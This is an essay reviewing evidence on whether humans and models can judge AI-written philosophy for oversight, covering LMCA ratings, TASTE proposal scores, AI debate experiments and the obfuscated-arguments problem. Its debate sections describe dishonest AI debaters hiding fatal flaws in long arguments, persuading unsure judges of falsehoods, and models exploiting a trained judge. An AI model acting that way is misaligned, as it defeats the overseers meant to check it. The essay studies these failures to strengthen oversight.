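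*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 8,015 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, and AI scores did so 71% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the human scores, because the people who made the decisions had read the human reviews. Combining both scores worked best, at 88%, so AI reviews may still be useful as a second opinion.

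### Should a judge care who wrote it?

Most of the studies above hid the author's identity to keep judges fair. Schwitzgebel argued in July 2026 that readers have good reason to want to know who wrote a text. In the extracts quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But he says readers have limited time and often can't check every detail, so they also need evidence about how good the evidence is. He thinks expert authorship is evidence of this kind, and that journals should reject papers written by AI.

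The earlier example of a judge who accepts 80% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones illustrates this. When 10% of the AI's arguments were sound, an accepted one had a 23% chance of being sound. If 30% of experts' papers are sound, one that the same judge accepts has a 53% chance of being sound. The judge would be right to trust the expert's paper more, even if both seemed equally good. But if AI papers were sound more often than experts' papers, the same reasoning would favour the AI.

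Schwitzgebel assumes they aren't, since he holds that "human experts think differently and better than LLMs". One commenter found this view too self-satisfied. Meng and colleagues' blind marks also count slightly against his assumption, though short answers to set questions are far easier to write than journal articles.

His other argument doesn't depend on how often AI is right. A philosopher might ask a model for a draft, agree with every sentence and send it out as their own views. Schwitzgebel thinks this is very different from writing it. Someone reading a draft can easily accept an approximate word where writing would have made them search for the right one. Experts also choose words for reasons they aren't aware of, so they may not notice when a model's phrasing leaves something out.

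This is awkward for AI oversight, because an overseer's job is to decide what to approve. Adelstein's ladder relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. If Schwitzgebel is right, recognising it feels easier partly because the reader does less of the thinking. An overseer could compensate by sketching an answer before reading the AI's, though this would take a lot of time.

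Readers may also have to stop assuming that a difficult passage will reward the effort. A commenter at Daily Nous, who had always assumed this with human authors, reported finding some of Claude's reasoning hard to follow and having no confidence that it made sense at all. The assumption is useful when reading Kant, but an overseer who applies it to an AI may supply an argument that isn't in the text.

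In another reply, Dale Miller pointed out that once a leading journal such as *Ethics* has published a paper, the journal's approval may be such strong evidence of the paper's quality that the author hardly matters. A commenter called Grumpy Logician disagreed, arguing that published papers vary greatly in quality and that the author has usually thought about the subject more than any referee. Miller answered that authorship helps readers judge a paper only if they know something about the author, so a paper by an unknown human might deserve no more attention than one by an AI.

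Matthew Braham asked whether people would refuse to read a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because an AI had found it. They surely wouldn't, but a program can check a proof, and Schwitzgebel's argument matters most when checking is hard. Braham's other example is more relevant. He and Claude both graded 49 answers to a question on his ethics exam, and he concluded that Claude had done better. He had missed things, been more lenient at some times than others, and favoured neat handwriting. This grading was much easier than judging new philosophy, because the answers were about 30 words long and Claude had a marking scheme based on Braham's lectures. But an overseer who reads AI essays all day will also get tired.

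Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's choice of words, but objected that journals have no public way to verify who wrote a paper, so they would have to rely on authors' honesty and editors' sense of what sounds human.

Editors' sense of what sounds human is not very reliable. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human ones. At those rates, if one submission in ten were AI-written, more than three-quarters of the papers reviewers flagged as AI would be human work. Leading models were much better than the reviewers at telling the two apart. But Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises philosophy referees against using AI detectors, on the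 grounds that their accuracy is questionable and using them may breach confidentiality.

### A human who vouches

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt propose in *Publishing Robots* that journals openly accept AI papers as long as a person sponsors each one. In their example, two logicians ask an AI to survey a large literature in an original way. They read the result, check its citations as they would for their own work, and submit it as an AI paper if they think it is excellent. The journal then sends it to referees as usual.

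Some argue that journals exist mainly to spread excellent philosophy. They think a journal should publish a brilliant paper even if its author admits to writing it in his sleep, so how a paper came about shouldn't matter. The blog Inframethodology (2026) rejects this view of publishing, arguing that good ideas will circulate anyway through working papers, seminars and emails.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes a related objection. When people assert something publicly, they stake some of their reputation on it, and others can ask them follow-up questions and watch their views develop. A sponsor restores part of this by putting a named person's reputation at stake. But the sponsor may be unable to explain why a particular step is in the paper, because they didn't come up with it.

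Sponsorship also depends on the kind of approval that Schwitzgebel distrusts. If a sponsor approves a paper uncritically, their approval is little evidence that the paper is good. Eva and colleagues suggest several limits to keep journals from being flooded, such as requiring three sponsors, allowing each philosopher one AI paper a year, or barring sponsors from submitting their own work to the same journal for a year. The last rule would probably do the most to make sponsors careful, because those who vouched for a mediocre paper would lose a chance to publish a good one. Requiring three sponsors would help only if they didn't all miss the same flaws.

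Sponsors could at least catch the simplest mistakes. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, describes a published ethics article that another academic challenged in March 2026, alleging that it contained invented citations and other signs of AI. Checking that a cited paper exists takes patience but not philosophical talent. Judging whether the argument is good is harder, and a sponsor's endorsement of it is only as reliable as the sponsor's judgement.

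## Whether experts agree when they rate philosophical arguments

If some people can judge philosophical work reliably, they should give similar ratings when they read the same arguments separately. Journal referees mostly don't. The experts who graded essays for MoReBench did, but other experts had already written what a good answer to each question should contain. The most direct evidence on whether people can agree without that help comes from Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated arguments, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation).

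Each item in LMCA pairs a position, which may be one sentence or a long essay, with a critique meant to refute it. People rate the critique, usually without having to decide whether the position is true. Cooper and colleagues expected rating critiques to be less subjective than rating conclusions, and they note that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments.

In September 2025 the dataset had 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects from ethics and decision theory to politics. Language models had written about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, and five other people contributed between 25 and 211 ratings each. The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). Cooper rated all but 16 of these critiques. The detailed figures on agreement come from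 the 2025 version.

### Seven ratings for each critique

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The two most important are centrality, which is how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength, which is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes.

Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is true if either of them is, which gives Z a 75% chance. Refuting X would lower this by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5, and it refutes about 17% of the position.

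The rubric also settles some disputes in advance. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers think dualism is false", adds nothing to a critique's strength. Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers a critique's correctness but usually not its strength. If a position is ambiguous, raters give extra weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. They also give little credit for a point that anyone who would write the position already knows.

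### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset attacks the old idea that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be from purely factual premises. It offers this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because premise 1 only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept it. A better critique is that premise 2, that all her beliefs are true, implies the moral claim that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

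Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen each rated both critiques. The table gives their ratings in that order, next to the ratings of the bad critique by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.

| Dimension | What it measures | Bad critique, people | Bad critique, Claude Opus 4 | Good critique, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims attacked | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
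| Strength | How far the critique refutes them | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

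Claude recognized that premise 1 is grammatically a description of a belief, but then argued that the belief contains a hidden "ought" and called the critique excellent. Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, and describe it as fairly typical because the model reached the wrong verdict without much thought.

The raters' agreement about the good critique is weaker evidence of skill than their low ratings of the bad one. The philosopher Mark Nelson, who published the Aunt Dahlia argument in 1995 as a serious counterexample, held that both premises are factual, so he presumably wouldn't have given full marks to a critique that says premise 2 isn't. The bad critique fails whether or not Nelson was right.

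### Agreement before and after discussion

Cooper and colleagues compare two sets of ratings by calculating a distance between them. The difference in overall score has a weight of 0.5, the difference in strength times centrality 0.2, clarity and correctness 0.1 each, and the other two dimensions 0.05 each. For the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia, Claude's ratings are 0.73 away from Cooper's, while Nguyen's are 0.045 away.

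Across the critiques that Cooper shared with each of her three main colleagues, the people were closer to her first ratings than GPT-5, then the best model, was:

| Rater | Shared critiques | Rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

Four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's ratings, and two more rated some of them. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss where they differed, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each rater's average distance from the group's final average was between 0.081 and 0.127. Afterwards it was between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5's average distance was 0.169.

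The figures after discussion partly reflect how the researchers calculated them, because each person's own ratings count towards the average. Colleagues who talk for eight hours may also converge for social reasons, whatever their instructions. The ratings from before discussion are therefore better evidence that people independently see the same thing.

Before the meetings, Cooper also rechecked most of her ratings, with the best models' judgements available for comparison. This cut the distance between her ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She thought rereading had helped much more than seeing the models' judgements. So much of the initial disagreement probably came from slips, and an overseer who reads each argument only once will make more slips than the final figures reflect.

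### What the raters disagreed about

Most of the large disagreements shrank until all raters were within 0.3 of each other, but three remained. One was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique uses the example of two people without legs, one born that way and the other mutilated at birth by the government. According to the critique, it would be odd to call only the first free to walk. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, and the other three rated it between 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the example was.

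Another critique concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The critique's overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about how far this point had already been taken into account.

Differences of interpretation caused more trouble than differences of opinion. One position holds that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique of this position relies on the view that an act can't be wrong unless it makes someone worse off, which many people find plausible. But that view faces serious objections, and raters weren't sure how much weight to give them. A rater who had never heard of the objections would probably rate the critique too highly, so knowledge of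 ethics affects the grade even here.

When two strength ratings between 0.2 and 0.8 differed by less than 0.3, raters sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for the difference, but they could usually explain the difference between 0.01 and 0.1. An overseer should therefore trust these ratings more for rejecting hopeless arguments than for ranking decent ones.

Raters who held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct ended up agreeing closely about how strong the critique was. This supports the idea that people can judge an argument without agreeing about its conclusion, but the result comes from a single critique, which the raters had discussed.

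### A ceiling of 85

The 2026 version of LMCA uses a simpler score for models. According to the research group Epoch AI, it is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall rating, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that a model with perfect judgement would score only about 85, because the human ratings contain random errors that no model could predict.

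A standard model of measurement error helps interpret this figure. It treats a rating as the critique's real quality plus random error. If real quality accounts for a share *r* of the variation in ratings, two raters' scores correlate at *r*, and a perfect judge's scores correlate with either rater's at √*r*. For the perfect judge's correlation to be 0.85, the correlation between the two raters has to be about 0.72.

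A correlation of 0.72 between two people would be high for philosophy, but the choice of critiques makes agreement easier. The average overall rating in the 2025 version was only a little over 0.3, and it is easy to agree that a very weak critique is weak. Model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote were almost always strong. The raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when a model had. Raters who only recognised the style of writing would therefore still agree fairly well.

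### Skill or a shared school

The ceiling also assumes that the raters' errors are random. People with similar training may make the same errors, and comparing their ratings won't reveal these errors.

The following invented figures illustrate how much this could matter. In one case, raters share only an ability to see real quality. In the other, they also share a philosophical school's taste, which is unrelated to quality.

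| | Skill alone | Skill plus a school's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Variation due to real quality | 72% | 42% |
| Variation due to the school's taste | 0% | 30% |
| Variation due to individual error | 28% | 28% |
| Correlation between two raters from the same school | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with an equally skilled rater from an unrelated school | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Correlation of one rater with real quality | 0.85 | 0.65 |

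Raters from the same school agree equally well in both cases, and only a rater from outside the school can distinguish the two. Adding more raters from the same school would average out their individual errors, but in the second case even the average rating of a thousand of them would correlate with real quality at only about 0.76.

LMCA's raters have unusually close ties. By August 2026 the four main raters all worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Cooper and Oesterheld have both worked on decision theory, one of the dataset's main subjects. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

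Their rubric also reflects one way of doing philosophy, in which readers treat an argument as a set of claims with probabilities attached and take those claims fairly literally. Suppose a philosopher claims only that a certain voting system resists tactical voting. The rubric gives a centrality of 0 to the critique that the system elects more extremists, because the philosopher never claimed that the system is better overall. Many analytic philosophers would approve of this score, but someone trained to ask what a text takes for granted, as many historians of philosophy and critical theorists are, might consider the critique highly relevant.

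Such people could rate the 52 shared critiques twice, first by their own standards and then with the rubric. If a Thomist, a Marxist and a scholar of Confucian ethics agreed with Cooper before they saw the rubric, a shared school of thought would be a poor explanation for their agreement. If they agreed only afterwards, that would show that people can learn to apply the rubric, which is useful for running a team of overseers, but it wouldn't show that the rubric is right. They would probably reject the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia with or without the rubric. Their ratings of middling critiques, and of those that depend on intuitions, seem much more likely to change.

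### How closely models match the raters

The 2025 paper provides a different kind of evidence by testing how well models ranked critiques of the same position, weighting errors more heavily when Cooper's ratings were further apart. Random ratings gave an error of 0.173, and GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080. Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company, even though the prompt didn't include the full rubric.

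This suggests that the ratings reflect something general reasoning helps with, since being better at other tasks shouldn't make a model better at matching the raters' shared preferences in style. But a more capable model is also better at predicting what a particular kind of expert will say, so its agreement with the raters isn't independent confirmation that they are right.

Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. The researchers guessed that companies had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it didn't carry over to philosophy. That may be changing. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a later, small test in which reasoning in writing reduced Claude Opus 4.8's error from 0.065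 to 0.050.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index gives LMCA a weight of 60% and two other tests, ACCoRD and DTBench, 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than "A". DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, and Epoch AI notes that a second expert checked every answer. A perfect model should score about 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91.

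As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on LMCA, 73.6, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to approach the ceiling in about a year. Models were already close to the ceiling on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly. They may have further to go on LMCA because judging open arguments is harder than answering questions with a right answer, or because part of what models still have to learn is the raters' taste.

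### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests whether a smaller model can learn from the ratings. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, rate each critique with a single digit and no written reasoning. They then trained it on several hundred human ratings, with larger penalties for larger errors. Training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus on critiques Qwen hadn't seen.

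Most of the gain came from rejecting bad critiques. In one test set, before training, Qwen gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the human expert had rated 0.1 or less, but to only 10% of the human-written critiques rated that low. After training, it gave none of these bad critiques such a high score. When an overseer has many bad arguments to read, rejecting more of them is the improvement that helps most.

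The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers had the critiques reworded. This suggests that it hadn't just learned to give lower ratings to writing in the style of a language model, although the untrained model may have been overrating fluent writing. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed. In a follow-up on part of the data, longer training more than halved Qwen's original error in English and nearly halved it in Mandarin.

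Training on these ratings can't correct mistakes that the raters share. The judge learns largely from one person's ratings, so it would also learn her blind spots. The researchers also expect problems if developers train other models to score well with the judge, because those models may exploit its weaknesses without reasoning any better.

### Judging safety proposals

A second dataset measures agreement on a related task, scoring research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them.

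These researchers agreed much less than the raters of LMCA seem to. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They came from a safety fellowship and an AI safety research centre, so they probably shared much of their background. Evidently a shared community isn't enough to produce agreement. The LMCA raters' agreement must have some further cause, but it could be their rubric or their closer collaboration as easily as their skill.

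The proposals were also harder to tell apart, because they had all passed several rounds of quality filtering. Judging a proposal involves guessing how an experiment will turn out as well as assessing an argument. In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from differing expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and 21% came from weighting importance, novelty and practicality differently. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal.

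To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. Scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion favoured the same proposal as the confident researcher 77% of the time, which is the benchmark's estimate of expert accuracy. A stricter comparison, using only researchers who had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered just 50 pairs.

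The 77% figure isn't circular, because the filters used one researcher's confidence and scores, and the check used other people's. But it measures agreement only on cases that one researcher found clear, so it doesn't mean that researchers agree about 77% of all proposals.

Agreement also differs from accuracy. If every pair has a right answer and each researcher independently finds it with probability *a*, two researchers will agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². In that case, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time, and even 53% agreement implies 62%. But researchers who share a bias could agree this often and be right less often.

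Some readers objected that the researchers had too little time. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. That is short for a research plan, and the number of misreadings suggests that the time limit mattered. With a day per proposal, researchers might agree more because they would make fewer mistakes, or less because they would have time to develop their own objections.

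The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models hadn't. Fable improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. Models also showed a version of the order effect found in philosophers. Swapping the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

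Fable matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter of the labels on the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models, contrary to the rubric, put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

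The lowest-scoring model Baig and colleagues tested got about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a guessing model could easily score 10 points above or below 50%, so a low score may be bad luck. But a score reliably below chance would mean that the model could distinguish the proposals and tended to pick the ones the researchers liked less. That could reflect poor judgement or a reasonable disagreement with ten people about what makes research worth doing.

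## What experiments with known answers show about judges

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, but researchers can measure how often a judge is right by using questions whose answers they already know. Most of these experiments come from research on scalable oversight, and nearly all use factual questions, so they test only part of what an overseer of AI philosophy has to do.

### Debates between models

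Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks an answer. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending it. If so, an ordinary judge could supervise systems that know far more, and exceptional judges would matter less.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges hadn't read. The debaters had the full story and could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help, 78% after hearing from a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% after a debate.

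The researchers also made the models more persuasive by having them write several versions of an argument and keeping the one a grader found most convincing. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive models led to more correct verdicts when another model argued against them, but to fewer when they advised the judge alone.

The judges in these debates may have benefited mainly from the quotations. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct. But an overseer reading an AI's essay on free will usually has the whole argument already, and no hidden text would settle the question.

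Two later experiments relied less on hidden evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and let debaters cite reference sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used statements about ten little-known technologies and gave debaters no special documents. The table shows how often human judges were right before and after hearing the arguments. For Khan and colleagues, the first figure comes from judges who had no help.

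| Experiment | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

The gain in the last row looks large partly because the debate group started well below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two answers. The final scores are a fairer comparison, and they differ by 9 points. The percentages imply fewer than 100 judges in each group, so chance could easily produce a gap that size. The 10-point gap in the COVID-19 experiment is more reliable because it comes from 448 sessions of each kind.

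Combining several judges' votes helped more than having the judges talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Group discussion after the debate added nothing.

Debate was less dependable with AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a second criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked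 the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them.

Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points less often in the three successful combinations. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate. An overseer could therefore ask a second model for one independent critique of an essay and check its claims. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether this would work where no program can verify the answer.

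### What makes a better judge

None of these debate experiments compared expert judges with novices. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed with the others and explained their answers well, but report no comparison with untrained judges. Rahman and colleagues compared people with mainstream and sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, whose accuracy after a debate was similar (71% and 69%). Carro and colleagues used only non-experts. Khan and colleagues also tested AI judges and found that more capable models judged better however strong the debaters were, which is the clearest sign that a judge's ability matters.

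Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, looked for traits that predict good judgement. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model that answered three of the four correctly. Talking to it raised their accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its answers.

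People who were good with numbers were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), as were people who were good at syllogisms (0.15). Neither skill predicted accuracy in the fuller statistical models. A version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, on which philosophers tend to do well, had no detectable link with accuracy. Offering a bonus made no difference either.

These correlations may understate how much such skills matter, because luck has a large effect on a score out of four. If people's true accuracy averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, even a perfect measure of that accuracy would correlate with their scores at only about 0.4. A longer test might identify good judges that this one missed.

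Knowledge of the subject probably helped participants in earlier work. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy is sensible, but it takes no skill at judging arguments, and it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

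### Persuasive and wrong

In the single-adviser sessions of the COVID-19 experiment, arguments for false claims often succeeded, though less often than arguments for true ones. When judges started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% of them changed their minds. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, 51% did.

Even that advantage may depend on how sure people are. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models persuaded unsure people equally well of truths and falsehoods. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people already confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

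In these experiments, the truth had no advantage with people who were unsure. This is a problem for overseeing philosophy, because a competent overseer should usually be unsure about a hard question in ethics. However, the experiments used questions with known answers, and an overseer can be unsure about a conclusion while being confident that a particular step in the argument doesn't follow.

Looking into a question for longer may not help. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the first study, participants who were shown arguments for both sides did better on the questions that the model got wrong, though their overall accuracy was no higher.

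### Errors nobody can find

Debate can fail even when the honest debater knows that the opponent is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the "obfuscated arguments" problem, which they had encountered in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often give a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that it must contain a mistake. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, and the judge has no good way to tell the two cases apart.

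Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. If one of 200 steps is wrong and the judge checks ten at random, the chance of finding the error is 5%. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for several other dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguity, but not for this one. Elasky and colleagues mention a more recent theoretical proposal, "prover-estimator debate", that aims to reduce the problem.

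The problem also limits how far debate can replace expertise. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check. Their confidence may depend on specialised concepts and years of examples. An experienced philosopher who suspects a flaw in an argument may be right, but she would lose a debate if her opponent asked where the flaw was and she couldn't say.

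Philosophy is especially vulnerable because its premises are rarely close to certain. In the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual step for the honest side to win. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the argument has a 74% chance of being sound. At 95% per step, which would be generous for many premises in ethics, the chance is 21%.

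Philosophical errors can also be hard to find in short arguments. In the fifth century BC, Zeno of Elea argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slower one who has a head start, because each time the fast runner reaches the place where the slower one was, the slower one has moved on. People knew the conclusion was false because they could watch one runner pass another, but it took more than two thousand years to develop the mathematics behind the now standard reply. An overseer can't check the repugnant conclusion by observation, so if they can't find a flaw in an argument for it, there may be no flaw.

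Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to defeat it. An overseer could follow this rule by preferring several independent lines of support to one long chain. But some long arguments are sound, and the overseer would have to set those aside too.

### Noticing a flaw and naming it

A judge can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. To study this, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) assembled five collections of worked solutions and arguments in which experts had marked or described the errors. The subjects include medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, but not philosophy. Some errors were a model's own mistakes. Others were deliberately inserted using models, and experts checked or rewrote many of these.

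The researchers also tested human experts on some of the material. The table shows how often the experts accepted correct items, how often they accepted flawed ones, and how often their description of the error in a flawed item matched the original annotator's.

| Material | Accepted when correct | Accepted when flawed | Named the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programs | 99% | 2% | Not tested |
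| Sentences in arguments about Lojban | 99% | 13% | 87% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 96% | 18% | 59% |
| Answers to hard medical questions | 92% | 56% | 34% |

The experts were good at accepting correct work in every subject, but how well they rejected flawed work varied widely. The programmers had an advantage, because anyone who thinks a program is wrong can look for an input that makes it fail. The medical questions were unusually hard, since the researchers had chosen mostly ones that GPT-4 got wrong. Even so, a judge who accepts 92% of good answers and 56% of bad ones isn't filtering out much. Philosophy has no test like running a program, so philosophers' results might look more like the clinicians' than the programmers'.

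The most relevant result comes from expert programmers looking for flaws in explanations of whether a program works. They named the flaw in 60% of the explanations that reached the wrong verdict, but in only 26% of those that reached the right verdict for bad reasons. An overseer is in a similar position when an AI gives a poor argument for something the overseer already believes. But the experts disagreed a good deal about what was wrong with these explanations, so some of their apparent failures may be reasonable differences of opinion.

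### From checkable questions to philosophy

A judge's record in law or programming helps in choosing an overseer of philosophy only if the skill carries over. *FindTheFlaws* gives some reason to doubt that it does, at least for models. OpenAI's o3-mini was among the best at finding errors in medicine and programming but did unusually poorly on legal arguments, where Anthropic's Claude models led. If skill at finding errors varies so much between subjects with known answers, it may vary more between those subjects and ethics.

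Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, has proposed a way to use whatever does carry over. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several very capable AI systems to reason in different ways. The systems might differ in how much weight they give intuitions, in how much they value simplicity over a close fit to the data, or in whether they trust intuitions about particular cases more than intuitions about general principles. Developers would test them all on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then put philosophical questions to the system that did best, and trust its answers.

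The plan appeals to anyone who doubts human judges, because nobody has to recognise good philosophy at the selection stage. The main objection is that philosophy may need something the tests don't measure. Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that success on checkable questions mostly comes from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics depends on having the right intuitions to begin with. Two systems could make identical forecasts even though one thinks only well-being matters and the other thinks promises matter too, so checking their forecasts against events would not favour either view.

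Selecting systems with these tests could even be counterproductive. People's untrained intuitions about infinity and probability are often mistaken, so the tests might favour a system that gives intuition almost no weight. That could be a good policy in mathematics, where proofs can replace intuition, but in ethics it might leave the system with few premises to reason from.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that training might also improve a system's starting intuitions. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't make that mistake. He also suggests combining the views of several top-scoring systems to reduce the influence of any one system's quirks. Both replies help with intuitions that come from a known bias, but they don't help much when people disagree about whether an intuition is a bias, as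 utilitarians and their critics do about the feeling that pushing a man in front of a boxcar is wrong.

Developers could also add philosophical cases with secure answers, as he suggested in the discussion at Forethought, but somebody has to choose them. For example, he claims in his own essay to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget any earlier waking. He says that when she wakes, she should think the probability of heads is one-third, but other philosophers say one-half. Using his answer in a test would select systems that agree with him.

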